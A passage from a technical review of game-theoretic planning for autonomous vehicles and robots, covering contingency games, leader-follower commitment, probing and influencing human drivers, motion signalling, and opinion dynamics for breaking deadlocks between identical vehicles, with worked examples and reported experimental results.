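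### Context-triggered contingency games

Contingency games need someone to supply the hypotheses, and they look only a few seconds ahead. *Context-Triggered Contingency Games for Strategic Multi-Agent Interaction* (Schweppe and Schmuck, 2025) adds an upper layer to address both limitations. This layer is a graph of situations, called contexts, connected by the moves that lead from one to the next. The ego vehicle makes some of these moves, and other agents make the rest. The designer states the long-term task in linear temporal logic, a formal language for requirements such as "always avoid this" and "eventually do that".

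Before the robot sets out, an algorithm turns the map and the task into a strategy template. The template rules out unsafe moves, lists moves the robot may make only a limited number of times, and marks groups of moves it must keep choosing from if the chance keeps coming up. It doesn't prescribe a single move for each context. Any strategy that follows these rules completes the task, provided the other agents behave as the specification assumes.

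While the robot is moving, the two layers work together at every time step.

1. The planner looks up the current context. The moves open to the other agents there become the hypotheses.
2. For each hypothesis, the template supplies a goal for the robot, preferably one that makes progress on the task.
3. The moves that the template forbids or limits become regions to avoid. The planner enforces such a limit only if the belief in the corresponding context is high enough, because it might conflict with the goal of another branch.
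4. A contingency game with these hypotheses, goals and limits produces the next control. If the context changes, the next game has a different list.

In the paper's main example, a robot must enter region 1 of a five-region floor, but another robot is already there, and the two must never be in that region at the same time. If the other robot stays, the first should drive around to region 2, where it can ask the other to leave. If the other robot is already leaving, the first should approach region 1 and wait outside. The contingency game blends these two plans according to the first robot's belief about whether the other is leaving.

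These hypotheses are closer to interaction modes than a pedestrian's destination is. At the narrow passage, the van's possible next moves would be to enter or to wait, which correspond to the two orders of passing. Each copy of the van would then have its own goal, so the copies would remain distinct. But the planner would still treat the order as the van driver's fixed intention.

Schweppe and Schmuck also wrote a faster solver. It replaces the multipliers with penalties for breaking constraints, which leaves far fewer unknowns. It also takes advantage of how most variables affect only a few others. For the longest plans they tested, it took 39 milliseconds on average for a merge with three cars, compared with 408 for the next fastest solver. For a car and a pedestrian at a crossing, it took 8 milliseconds, compared with 1.7 seconds. Its paths differed slightly from the reference solutions.

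The whole system was tested in demonstrations rather than trials. Without the contingency game, a TurtleBot 4 replanning 20 times a second drove straight into region 1 and was still there when the other robot came in, which broke the rule. With the contingency game, it anticipated the other robot's move, headed for region 2 instead, and reached region 1 sooner once the other robot had left. In a motorway simulation, a car using ordinary MPC with a short horizon pulled out in front of a faster car and forced it to brake. With the contingency game and the same short horizon, the car held back. Neither comparison included a planner that inferred the other agent's intent and then acted on the most likely one, so the results don't show how much of the benefit came from branching and how much from simply anticipating the other agent.

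### Several branching times

A single branching time, t_b, works poorly with several other road users, because a nearby pedestrian usually reveals her intent before one further away. The planner must either delay branching until everyone's intent is clear or assume it knows intents that are still uncertain. *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games*, a paper from September 2026, gives each person a separate branching time. The car's plan splits when the first intent becomes clear, and each branch splits again when the next one does.

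To keep this manageable, the solver treats each combination of intents as a separate game and solves the games in parallel. It then averages the car's early controls within each group of combinations that the car can't yet tell apart, penalises departures from that average, and repeats.

In 100 simulated encounters with two pedestrians, one behind the other, the car got past both safely and in time in 94 runs with separate branching times and in 66 with a single one. In the 62 runs where both versions succeeded, separate branching times lowered the value of the planner's objective function by 15% and the variation in the controls by 26%. In four runs, the car succeeded with a single branching time but failed with separate ones. Failures were most common when the second pedestrian was close behind the first and moved late. In some failures the car stopped with no workable way forward, and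 in others the solver had not converged and the car came closer to a pedestrian than the safety distance allowed.

The average planning step took 0.46 seconds instead of 1.72, but the simulation needed a new control every 0.2 seconds. Four uncertain cars on a motorway gave 16 combinations, and the median time was 2.14 seconds. The method's answer is also not guaranteed to be an equilibrium.

### When certainty comes late or never

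All of these plans assume that the uncertainty will resolve, but it may not. Suppose that coasting at the passage adds 1 second of delay and reveals the order with probability r, and that the ego vehicle creeps if the order is not revealed. At q = 0.5, the expected delay is 1 + 2r + 4(1 − r) = 5 − 2r seconds. This is less than the 4 seconds for creeping immediately only if r is above one half. A planner that assumes the order will always be revealed calculates a delay of 3 seconds whatever r is.

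Replanning updates the planner's belief, but it can repeat the mistake of expecting certainty too soon. If the planner assumes at every step that it will be certain one second later, the car can keep approaching until one of its options disappears. At the passage it can still stop and lose some time, but on a slip road it may run out of lane. *Optimizing Trajectory-Trees in Belief Space* (2026) explicitly assumes full knowledge after one planning cycle so that the subproblems are nearly independent and quick to solve.

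The plan may even delay A's learning whether B will go or yield. Its first part is the same in both cases, so B can't tell from it which car A expects to go first. If B's planner works the same way, both cars approach at similar speeds, each waiting for the other to commit to going or yielding.

### Missing hypotheses and growing trees

A contingency plan is safe only for the futures it includes. If B starts into the passage, hesitates and stops halfway, a tree with branches for "goes" and "yields" has no branch that fits. Peters and colleagues rely on replanning to handle changes in the set of hypotheses, and leave automatic discovery of hypotheses to future work. Zheng and colleagues suggest requiring every branch to end in a state from which the car can stay safe indefinitely, and putting a simpler safety filter behind the planner. That filter also depends on assumptions, including a valid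 model of the vehicle.

Longer lists take more computing time. If each of n other drivers has two options, there are 2ⁿ combinations, and the computing time for Peters and colleagues' method generally grows with the cube of the total size of the plans. Going from 2 combinations to 16 would multiply it by roughly 500, even without counting the extra cars. Parallel solvers reduce the time. *Fast and Scalable Game-Theoretic Trajectory Planning with Intentional Uncertainties* also reduces it by showing that a contingency game can be treated as a potential game with one extra constraint, which turns it into a single optimisation problem. Neither approach changes the number of combinations, so a planner in dense traffic still has to leave some out, and the one that actually happens may be among them.

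*Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) uses a learned model instead of a hand-written list. The model simulates many futures for a candidate plan, and the planner sorts them into two groups by what the agent would observe at the branching point. The agent must follow the same plan in futures that look alike at that point. For each group, the planner either keeps the original plan or switches to an alternative, whichever reaches the goal sooner on average. Two groups are few for a busy junction, but they correspond to differences the agent could observe.

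This also gives the planner a reason to seek information. In one of the paper's examples, a good plan checks a switch first and then walks to whichever door is open. It scores well because the check distinguishes the possible futures. A contingency game offers no such incentive because its branching time is fixed during each optimisation, so a plan scores no better for resolving the uncertainty sooner. If rolling forward a metre would make the van's driver either brake or accelerate, the score would not include the value of learning which.

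## Influencing the other driver's choice

Rolling forward a metre at the passage may reveal the van driver's intention, and it may also change it. A planner can use the ego vehicle's movement to commit, to signal or to probe, and a single movement often does all three. Committing the vehicle to going first makes yielding the van driver's best response. Signalling shows what the vehicle is about to do but leaves it free to do something else. Probing means moving to see how the other driver reacts.

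### Commitment

Economists model commitment as a Stackelberg, or leader-follower, game, which Zhang and colleagues' merging planner also uses. The follower's best reply to the leader's plan a is:

b*(a) = the plan b that minimises J_B(a, b).

The leader anticipates this and chooses the plan a that minimises J_A(a, b*(a)).

Suppose A leads at the narrow passage. If A goes, B's best reply is to yield, since B loses 4 by yielding and 100 by going. A then loses nothing. If A yields, B goes and A loses 4. A therefore goes. Naming a leader gives this game a single solution, so a planner that assumes it leads never faces equilibrium uncertainty, but the other driver may not share that assumption.

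In *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (2026), a yes-or-no input to the controller specifies whether the ego vehicle is the leader. On an open road, nobody sets that input for both cars. If both controllers have the same setting, the cars miscoordinate.

Commitment also fails if the other driver doesn't notice it. Suppose B would go first if left alone, but yields if it sees that A has committed. If B fails to notice with probability r, A loses 100r on average by going and 4 by yielding, so committing is better for A only if r is below 4%. The earlier threshold was higher, at 9.4%, because B might have yielded too, in which case A would have lost 10 by waiting. Here A knows that B will use the passage at once if A lets it.

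Both cars may try to commit, in which case they face the equilibrium problem a second or two earlier. If both cars wait when both hold back, committing and holding back have the same costs as going and yielding in the original table, so A should commit only if the chance that B will also commit is below 9.4%.

A commitment must also be hard to undo. The Cold War strategist Herman Kahn described a player of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see it. A planner that replans ten times a second has not committed itself, because its next plan will brake if B keeps coming. At 5 m/s, with braking at 3 m/s², A can still stop until it is 4.2 metres from the passage. If B is travelling at the same speed and its driver takes a second to react, B needs 9.2 metres to stop. When both cars are equally far from the passage, A therefore becomes committed too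 late for B to respond by stopping.

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it was the best to announce but is no longer the best to carry out. *When the Correct Model Fails* (2025) connects this property to a problem for leaders that learn about the follower as they go. Even a leader with a correct model of the follower's replies may not find its best strategy by optimising against that model. Time-consistent feedback strategies can still have this problem, which occurred frequently in the paper's simulations.

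### Early leader-follower planners

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, built a planner that treats the human driver as a follower. They first learned a reward function from recorded human driving. For each candidate plan, the planner then computed the driver's best reply over a short horizon, on the assumption that the driver could foresee the car's plan that far ahead. The slope of the car's reward R with respect to its own controls u_A has two parts:

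dR/du_A = ∂R/∂u_A + (∂R/∂u_H) · (∂u_H*/∂u_A).

The first part is the direct effect of the car's controls. The second is their effect through the human's best reply, u_H*.

This planner produced several manoeuvres that nobody had programmed. The car merged in front of a driver to slow them down, blocked two lanes to move them into a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection to get them to go first. Ten licensed drivers then encountered the car in a simple driving simulator. They drove significantly slower when the car planned to slow them than when it planned only for its own speed and safety. They also moved towards the side the car was steering them to, and went first at the intersection significantly more often when the car planned for that. Their paths did not match the model exactly, and drivers may respond differently on a road, where a crash could injure them.

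Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, objected that a human driver can't see several seconds of another car's plan and may try to influence that car in turn. In their alternative model, the driver reacts at each half-second step only to the car's current action. The computation starts five seconds ahead and works backwards over a grid of positions and speeds. For each action the car could take, it assigns exponentially higher probabilities to replies that are better for the driver, then averages the car's reward over those replies. It keeps the action with the highest average. The resulting table of long-term values guides a second planner, which looks half a second ahead with a more detailed model of the vehicle.

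In a simulated overtaking manoeuvre, the short-range planner alone left the car stuck behind the human. With the table, the car first drove up close behind the driver to press them to change lanes, and if that didn't work, it overtook on the other side. This is still aggressive driving. But when Fisac and colleagues added the human-response term from the 2016 planner to their short-range planner, the car tried to merge before it had passed the other car, and the two collided. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) also observed that cars planned with game theory "are starting to become more aggressive".

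Confidence in the model of the human also affected whether the car overtook. When Fisac and colleagues made the modelled driver erratic enough, the car stayed behind because overtaking became too risky. Every driver in these tests was simulated.

### Persuading a driver who expects to lead

In later planners, leadership can change during the encounter. *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (He, Dong and Li, 2025) simulates an automated car and a human driver approaching an intersection. A leader assumes the other will yield, while a follower plans for the worst the other might do and therefore gives way. The simulated human watches the car, estimates which role it has taken, and may switch to the opposite role. The car plans over a tree of possible futures in which its own motion changes the chance of that switch.

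When both vehicles played their roles, a human who started as leader reached the intersection first in all 1,000 runs. The table shows how often the automated car arrived first when it planned its actions to persuade the human to switch roles. "Willingness" is the probability that the human switches when the car's behaviour suggests it.

| Human's willingness | Car's estimate of it | Human starts as leader | Human starts as follower |
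|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 87.8% | 96.4% |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 82.9% | 96.5% |
| 0.30 | 1.00 | 78.1% | 96.6% |
| 1.00 | 0.98 | 78.9% | 96.4% |
| 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.0% | 38.9% |

The sudden change in the last row comes from a safety limit that caps the predicted risk of a conflict at 2%, so a car that predicts a 5% chance of the human refusing to switch gives up the attempt. Overestimating the human's willingness reduced the car's success much less, and no run ended in a collision. However, a driver with a willingness of 0.3 who gets five chances to switch will do so 83% of the time. The tests did not include a driver who never switches, the kind most likely to expose a false assumption about who leads.

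With more cars, planning requires a priority order. *TSC* (2026), a method for training many cars together, treats each car's higher-priority neighbours as its leaders. This makes each car's task easier to learn, but the cars still have to use the same priority order.

### Influence over repeated encounters

Drivers may yield less often to an assertive car after repeated encounters with it. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, tested this with a leader-follower planner designed to slow people down. Each participant met the car 36 times on motorways, at intersections and at roundabouts. The 45 online participants chose whether to yield or pass, and ten others drove in a simulator. Both groups yielded less often by the end. Online, the change was significant on the motorway and at the intersection, but not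 at the roundabout, where people had rarely yielded even at the start.

Sagheb and colleagues then built a planner that treats the human's strategy as a hidden state that changes from one encounter to the next. Twenty people drove against this planner, the original, and a version of the original with random noise in its controls. After 30 encounters in each setting, only the new planner was still slowing people on the motorway and crossing ahead of them at the intersection. It caused fewer collisions than the other two at the intersection and about as many as the noisy one on the motorway.

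Participants also found the new planner harder to predict than the others. The car kept its influence partly because people couldn't learn how to get round it. This is a poor basis for coordination, because a driver who can't predict the car can't form a stable expectation about who goes first.

### Signalling by motion

Signalling takes the opposite approach by making the vehicle's choice easier to read. In 2013, the roboticists Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa distinguished predictable from legible motion. Predictable motion is what an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect, while legible motion lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly. A legible path often exaggerates the difference between goals, for example by swinging wide to the left of an obstacle when a shorter path would leave it unclear which side the robot will pass on.

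The speed example from the narrow passage shows why exaggeration helps. Suppose B now measures A's speed, with the same predictions and even odds at the start. If a single measurement gives 4 m/s, the predicted speed for yielding, there is still a 12% chance that A will go, so B should still yield if going and yielding are its only options. A measurement of 3.5 m/s instead lowers the chance to 1.8%, and B can go. But exaggeration has a limit, because if A slows to 1 m/s, B may suspect that A is parking or has broken down.

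Braking early is a simple form of legible motion. If A is 20 metres from the passage at 5 m/s and brakes at 3 m/s² as late as possible, its speed drops to 4 m/s only after 3.5 seconds. If it brakes gently from the start, at about 0.6 m/s², it reaches 4 m/s after 1.6 seconds. A stops at the same place either way. If A was going to wait anyway, signalling earlier has little or no disadvantage for it, and B can see almost two seconds sooner that A is slowing and keep its own speed.

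Reversing at an intersection, as the car did in the 2016 experiments, is a stronger signal because the car gives up ground it would need to go first. Movement can also replace eye contact. In *Ghost Driver*, Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016) hid a driver in a car-seat costume and observed 67 people who met the apparently driverless car at a crosswalk and a traffic circle. People generally managed the encounter smoothly, except when the car moved into the crosswalk just as they were about to step out.

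### External displays

Designers have also tried lights, symbols and text on the outside of the car. In a virtual-reality experiment that de Clercq and colleagues published in 2019, 28 people held down a button whenever they felt safe to cross. When the car was yielding, they felt safe for more of its approach if it had a display. But Clamann and colleagues found in 2017 that pedestrians facing a display still relied mainly on the vehicle's distance and speed.

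A display is also easy to misuse. "After you" is believable at the passage, because a car gains nothing by sending that message and then going. "I'm going first" is less believable, because any car could display it to get the other to yield. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk. If both cars display "I'm going first", neither driver learns anything. Acceleration is more informative because it leaves the car less distance in which to stop, but for the same reason it is more dangerous if the other driver doesn't notice it.

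A message meant for one person may also reach another. A pedestrian on the far kerb may take a car's "walk" message as permission to cross, although the car has checked only the near kerb. Motion is ambiguous in the same way, since a car that slows may be yielding to somebody else.

### Probing and dual control

When the ego vehicle doesn't know what the other driver will do, it can choose a movement because of the reaction it will draw from that driver. Control engineers call this dual control, a term that dates from 1960, because an action both moves the system and changes how much the controller will know later.

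In the earlier example with even odds, a sign that was right 99 times in 100 saved about one second more than a sign that was right nine times in ten. If coasting produces the weaker sign and rolling forward produces the stronger one, rolling forward is worthwhile if the extra second saved outweighs its drawbacks, including any added risk.

The simplest way to make a planner seek such information is to add a bonus for it. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, had their car maximise its ordinary reward plus

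λ · [H(b_now) − H(b_next)],

where H is the entropy of its belief about the driver and λ sets the value of information. To find out whether a driver was paying attention, the car nudged into the driver's lane, braked in front of them or inched into an intersection. Eight people drove in a simulator, sometimes attentively and sometimes while playing a game on a phone. The probing car identified their state significantly more accurately than one that only watched. But braking in front of a driver who might be looking at a phone puts the risk on the person least able to respond. The car did brake less and back off once it detected distraction.

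Probes can also help the other driver. In another test, the car slowed and moved aside to find out whether a driver beside it wanted to merge. A driver who did could then merge sooner, although the car had no reward for helping.

In *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023), an automated car first tests how fast the driver behind it wants to go. Passive observation would suggest that the driver wants to go only as fast as the car in front, because the driver can't go any faster. If the preferred speed is above a cutoff, such as 23 m/s, the automated car slows beside a gap in the next lane until the driver moves over.

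λ is hard to set. If it is too high, the car provokes people in order to learn things it doesn't need to know. *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction* (Hu and Fisac, 2022) avoids the bonus by taking into account what the car expects to learn when it plans. In the paper's motorway example, the car doesn't know which lane the human driver prefers or how distracted the driver is. At each step, the planner does the following.

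1. Start from the current state and the current belief about the driver.
2. Draw a few possible combinations of lane preference, distraction and random disturbance. Each begins a branch of a tree.
3. On each branch, predict how the driver would respond to the car's planned action, and update the belief with Bayes' rule as if the car had seen that response.
4. Branch again from the new states and beliefs. After a small number of steps, stop branching and extend each path without further learning.
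5. Choose the controls for the whole tree together to minimise the expected cost. Apply the first one, then start again.

When the optimiser changes the car's plan, the predicted responses and beliefs also change. An action that helps the car tell attentive drivers from distracted ones therefore lowers the expected cost further along the tree, because the car can then treat them differently. Information that doesn't improve the car's later actions doesn't lower this cost, so the planner doesn't choose actions just to obtain it.

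Hu and Fisac compared this planner with one that used an information bonus and three that did not probe, including the strategy-alignment method of Peters and colleagues. They ran 100 simulations for each setting of each planner. The new planner gave the best trade-off between avoiding collisions and performing well on the planning objective. The planner with the bonus also had few collisions, but consistently did worse on that objective. In one run, the new planner approached along the middle of the road, which revealed the driver's lane preference and left room to escape to either side. When the driver moved left, the car swerved right and passed safely, while all three planners that did not probe collided. In another run, strategy alignment stayed behind a driver who would have made room, because it never tested whether the driver would.

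Even at the planner's boldest setting, the collision rate stayed below 15%, but that is still far too high for a road. The planner penalised collisions without forbidding them, and the simulated drivers came from the same type of game solver that the planner used to predict them. Each plan took 0.48 seconds to compute with one human and 4.03 seconds with three, but the car needed a new control every 0.2 seconds.

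### Exploiting a car that always yields

People can probe the automated car too. If B learns that A always yields, B should always go. A then loses 4 seconds in every encounter, compared with an average of 2 if the two took turns. To make B yield, A would have to convince B that the chance of A going anyway is more than 9.4%, and a car that reliably detects others and stops for them can't honestly do that.

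In 2018 the urban planning researcher Adam Millard-Ball applied this reasoning to pedestrians at crossings. Suppose a pedestrian would accept a 10-second wait to avoid a 0.1% chance of being hit. That pedestrian would wait for human drivers who fail to stop one time in a hundred, but would step out in front of an automated car that fails one time in ten thousand. Millard-Ball concluded that pedestrians could step out with impunity. This could make city streets more pleasant to walk in, but it could also slow automated cars so much in urban traffic that fewer people would want them.

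There is little direct evidence that people learn to do this. In another experiment by Sagheb and colleagues, 11 people walked back and forth across a room to build a tower of blocks while a drone crossed their path. The drone always backed off once a person came within a fixed distance. People seemed to insist on going first more often as they got used to the drone. It spent more time reversing in the last eight crossings than in the first eight, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.09, which corresponds to a one-sided test).

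A second drone varied the distance at which it gave way, and it spent significantly less time reversing. Varying the distance makes testing the drone less attractive only because the person can no longer be sure when it will yield. A car that did the same would sometimes stop later than it safely could. Fines for stepping out or cutting in would deter exploitation without this risk, though they would also restrict people on foot to benefit those in cars. Companies can also make their cars more assertive, as some robotaxi operators have.

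### Arguments for and against steering other drivers

A car on a shared road can't avoid influencing other drivers, since even waiting at the passage changes the other driver's best reply. The case for deliberate influence starts from this fact. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, a National Academies chapter, presents influence as a way to guide people towards safer outcomes. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) proposes that automated cars steer human drivers into arrangements that let a road carry more traffic, and acknowledges that optimising the car's reward can "implicitly manipulate" what those drivers do.

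If A yields to a driver, B, who would have gone first, A loses 4 seconds and B loses none. If A commits instead and there is a 3% chance that B doesn't notice, A's expected loss falls from 4 to 3, but B's rises from 0 to about 6.9. A planner that minimises only A's expected loss would commit, while one that gave both people equal weight would commit here only if B was certain to notice.

Equal weights don't always favour yielding. When A is towing a trailer and would lose 20 by giving way, committing to go first lowers the combined loss as long as B fails to notice the commitment less than about 8% of the time. Influencing B is easier to defend when it corrects an inefficient order like this than when it saves the car's own passengers a few seconds. However, B can't see or contest the calculation.

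*Courteous Autonomous Cars* proposes making the planner account for the other driver's interests. One simple version adds w times B's extra delay to A's cost. As leader, A then yields if w is above 1, because going would add 4w to its cost and yielding would add 4. But if both cars act as leader and both are this courteous, both yield and lose 10. Courtesy changes which order a leader prefers, but the cars still need a way to settle which one leads.

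Fairness is harder to judge from one encounter. A planner that learns who gives way will most often make cautious drivers yield, along with cyclists and pedestrians, who face the greatest harm in a collision. A human driver with that habit affects the people on one commute, but a software update can spread it to a whole fleet overnight.

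## Settling roles during the encounter, even between identical vehicles

Suppose two automated cars running the same software meet at the narrow passage. They are the same distance from the entrance, and their sensor readings are mirror images. If the software always gives the same output for the same input, both cars go or both yield. They can't reach either of the two useful equilibria, in which one car goes and the other yields.

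### Why identical vehicles get stuck

Qi and colleagues state the problem using an operation τ that swaps the two vehicles in a situation s. Strategies σ₁ and σ₂ are identical if σ₁(s) = σ₂(τ(s)) in every situation, so that each vehicle does what the other would do in its place. In a symmetric situation, τ(s) = s, so both take the same action. Memory doesn't help if their histories are mirror images too. The robotaxi blockages mentioned earlier fit this pattern, and another standoff followed in December 2025.

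When two cars each try to infer what the other will do, they can make things worse. Suppose both approach at 5 m/s, the speed of a car that means to go first. Each concludes that the other is going first and slows to 4 m/s. Each then concludes that the other is yielding and speeds up again. *Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments* (Sinhmar, Srivastava and Leonard, 2026) calls this repeated adjustment without progress a livelock, as opposed to a deadlock, in which everyone stops. The cars would avoid it if only one of them adapted, or if one reacted clearly sooner than the other.

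Random waiting times can break the tie, but the waits must be longer to make it less likely that both cars go at once. Suppose each car stops, waits for a random time of up to 5 seconds and then goes, unless it has seen the other car start. If it takes half a second to notice the other car moving, 19% of encounters end in a false start, with both cars setting off. The first car sets off after 1.7 seconds on average. Raising the maximum wait to 20 seconds reduces false starts to 4.9%, but the first car then waits 6.7 seconds on average. Two copies of a program that start from the same random seed would also draw the same waiting times. Qi and colleagues add that methods which inject random disturbances don't guarantee an end to the deadlock and may break safety constraints.

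### Opinions that push each other apart

Nonlinear opinion dynamics can turn a very small difference between two vehicles into opposite roles. The model comes from Bizyaeva, Franci and Leonard (2020), in *Nonlinear Opinion Dynamics with Tunable Sensitivity*, who designed it for groups that have to choose between options with little evidence that one is better. Each agent has an opinion z, which here is just a number. At the passage, a positive z favours going first, a negative z favours yielding, and zero is neutral. For two cars, A's opinion changes at the rate

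dz_A/dt = −d·z_A + u·tanh(α·z_A + γ·z_B) + b_A.

- The damping d pulls the opinion back towards zero.
- The attention u sets how strongly the opinions inside the tanh function affect the change.
- The gain α makes an existing opinion reinforce itself.
- The coupling γ sets the effect of B's opinion. It is negative at the passage, so B's preference for going first pushes A towards yielding.
- The bias b_A represents a preference that A already has.

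The tanh function is nearly a straight line around zero and levels off at −1 and 1, which stops opinions from growing without limit. In older models, agents averaged their opinions, and the pull between two agents grew as their opinions moved apart. Bizyaeva and colleagues point out that such agents can only end up agreeing.

Qi and colleagues apply the model to their two robots that must choose different charging bays. A robot goes left if its opinion is zero or more and right if it is negative. The opinions follow

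dz₁/dt = −3z₁ + 3 tanh(3(z₁ − z₂)), and
dz₂/dt = −3z₂ + 3 tanh(3(z₂ − z₁)).

Near zero, tanh(x) is almost equal to x, so the two rates are about 6z₁ − 9z₂ and 6z₂ − 9z₁. The sum of the opinions therefore changes at −3 times its current value, so any opinion the robots share shrinks toward zero. The difference between the opinions grows at 15 times its current value. If time is in seconds, a difference of 0.001 grows to 0.1 in about 0.3 seconds, and starting from a difference a thousand times smaller adds only about half a second. Growth stops when one opinion is close to 1 and the other close to −1, and the robots then go to different bays.

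If the opinions start exactly equal, they stay equal and decay to neutral, and the rule above sends both robots left. In real robots, sensor noise and slight differences in timing make the starting opinions differ. The method therefore still depends on chance, as random waiting does. Its advantage is that each robot responds to the other's growing opinion before committing itself, so an initial conflict is much less likely to carry over into their actions.

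This happens only if attention is high enough. In the charging-bay equations, the neutral state becomes unstable only when attention exceeds 0.5, and the example uses 3. Below the threshold, even a difference in opinion dies out. In *Proactive Opinion-Driven Robot Navigation around Human Movers*, a 2022 paper, the robot quickly picks a side to pass on when its attention to a person's movement rises above its threshold. Once it has passed, its opinion returns to neutral. *Spiking Nonlinear Opinion Dynamics (S-NOD) for Agile Decision-Making*, by Cathcart, Belaustegui and colleagues (2024), adds a term to the model so that agents can respond faster when circumstances change.

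### Early versions based on games and racing data

Choosing these parameters for each new task was difficult. Hu, Nakamura and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Coordination through Game-Induced Nonlinear Opinion Dynamics*, calculated them from a game instead. In their example, two cars approach a toll station with two booths. A solver computes the cars' costs for each of the four combinations of booths. The method converts each car's opinions into probabilities of choosing each booth, and changes those opinions in the direction that lowers the car's expected cost. The strength of the coupling depends on how much one car's choice affects the other's cost.

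With two cars and two options, the neutral state can become unstable only if both cars lose by making the same choice, or both lose by making different ones. The test for each driver is the total cost of the two outcomes in which the drivers do the same thing, minus the total cost of the other two. At the passage, this is 100 + 10 − 0 − 4 = 106 for both drivers. Because the results have the same sign, the method can break a tie there if attention is high enough.

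The method raises attention according to a "price of indecision", which is a car's expected cost while it is undecided divided by the cost of its best option. Suppose the passage takes 10 seconds to drive through and B is going first. If A is equally likely to go or yield, its expected cost is 62 seconds, compared with 14 if it yields, so the ratio is about 4.4. The method uses the largest ratio across the other car's possible choices.

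In simulation, the cars stayed undecided while far from the booths because the choice did not yet affect their costs. Attention then rose sharply, and both cars passed through safely. In another run, a car that was cut off took the booth with the lower reward. When it instead planned for how its own movement would affect the opinions, it reached the better booth. These runs were illustrative, and the researchers started the cars with small nonzero opinions so that they could leave the neutral state.

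In *Think Deep and Fast*, Hu, Fisac and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to set the parameters from the positions and motion of racing cars. The opinions became weights in the car's cost function, for example on overtaking or moving to the outside of a bend. The table gives the share of 100 simulated races in which the car stayed on the track and did not collide.

| Planner | Rivals like those in training | More aggressive rivals | Trained on human driving |
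|---|---|---|---|
| Neural opinion dynamics | 95% | 91% | 81% |
| Network that sets the weights directly | 95% | 82% | 78% |
| Imitation of recorded driving | 90% | 66% | 62% |

The network that sets the weights directly is the fairest comparison, because it also learned from a game. Opinion dynamics helped most against aggressive rivals. The difference after training on human driving is too small to conclude much from 100 races. All these races test quick decisions against an opponent, not how two identical cars settle who goes first. Hu and colleagues also warn that the planner may stick to a decision that is no longer safe, and suggest adding slower negative feedback to let it drop old decisions.

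### Opinion-guided strategies

In August 2026, Qi and colleagues published an opinion-guided strategy that makes opinion dynamics part of a more general method. For every situation, the strategy starts with a set of admissible joint behaviours, the combinations of actions that count as successful coordination. At the passage there are two, one for each order in which the vehicles can go through. Going and yielding are both rational there because each belongs to one of these combinations. An action is robust if it works with every rational action the other vehicle might take.

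Neither going nor yielding is robust at the passage until the ego vehicle knows which the other vehicle will do. Once it knows, the opposite action is robust. The method uses this as follows.

1. Divide each vehicle's actions into groups and label them with the signs of an opinion, for example + for going and − for yielding.
2. Choose a pairing rule that gives the ego vehicle's sign for each sign of the other vehicle. At the passage, the rule is to take the opposite sign.
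3. For each group of the other vehicle's actions, find an action with the paired sign that works with every rational action in the group.
4. During the encounter, let the opinions develop for a short reserved time. Then carry out the action that matches the ego vehicle's sign, and repeat at the next decision.

If the other vehicle follows a rational strategy and doesn't react, a strategy of this kind can guarantee coordination if and only if step 3 succeeds in every situation. When both vehicles react, their pairing rules must also be compatible. If A always takes the opposite sign to B while B always copies A, no pair of signs satisfies both rules. Identical vehicles need a rule that returns the original sign when applied twice, such as taking the opposite sign.

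The full guarantee also requires that attention is above the threshold and that the opinions settle within the reserved time while the situation stays the same. The vehicles then reach an admissible outcome from almost any starting opinions. The convergence analysis assumes that the vehicles have no biases, use equal gains and can read each other's opinions directly.

Without communication, each vehicle has to estimate the other's opinion from its motion. For two cars on a street, the estimator compares the other car's velocity with the manoeuvres that would be rational for that car. A moving manoeuvre scores higher the more closely its direction matches the car's, and waiting scores higher the slower the car is moving. The sign of the estimate depends on which group of manoeuvres contains the best match. The guarantee still holds if the estimates are accurate enough for the opinions to reach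 a matching pair, but the researchers don't say how large the errors can be.

### Three case studies

The first case study is a simulated motorway merge. The actions are speeds, which the method divides into a slow group and a fast group. The ego vehicle estimates the other car's speed from the distance that car covers in a short time, then merges in front or behind. It merged safely in all 100 trials with cars that kept a randomly chosen speed, and in all 100 trials with cars that used the same strategy as the ego vehicle but had random biases.

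In the second, two simulated robot arms sort coloured cubes across a shared table. Each arm has one opinion about using the left or right side and another about passing above or below the other arm. Attention rises above the threshold only for the opinion needed at the current stage. The arms completed the task in all 20 trials, compared with 3 of 20 without coupled opinions and 11 of 20 with a fixed leader. Trials with a fixed leader often failed partly because the follower kept waiting even when the leader was stuck.

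The third case study is closest to the narrow passage. Two simulated cars meet in a street with room for one, and either can pull into a side space to let the other through. The planner divides the area into a 3 × 3 grid and allows five actions: forward, back, left, right and wait. It computes the equilibria in each state and keeps all those in which the cars choose definite actions. The table shows cross-play results for four strategies, as the percentage of 100 runs that succeeded for each pairing. A car "fixed on A" or "fixed on B" always plays its part in that equilibrium. The rule-based strategy gives priority to the car nearer the contested space.

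| Vehicle 1 | Vehicle 2 opinion-guided | Vehicle 2 rule-based | Vehicle 2 fixed on A | Vehicle 2 fixed on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Opinion-guided** | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| **Rule-based** | 100 | 76 | 48 | 51 |
| **Fixed on A** | 100 | 52 | 100 | 0 |
| **Fixed on B** | 100 | 65 | 0 | 100 |

Cars fixed on different equilibria always failed, although either equilibrium would have worked if both cars had followed it. The priority rule failed in 24% of runs even when both cars used it, because noise and delay led them to disagree about which had priority when their distances were similar. The opinion-guided car succeeded with every partner, but a hundred runs without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3% in any one pairing.

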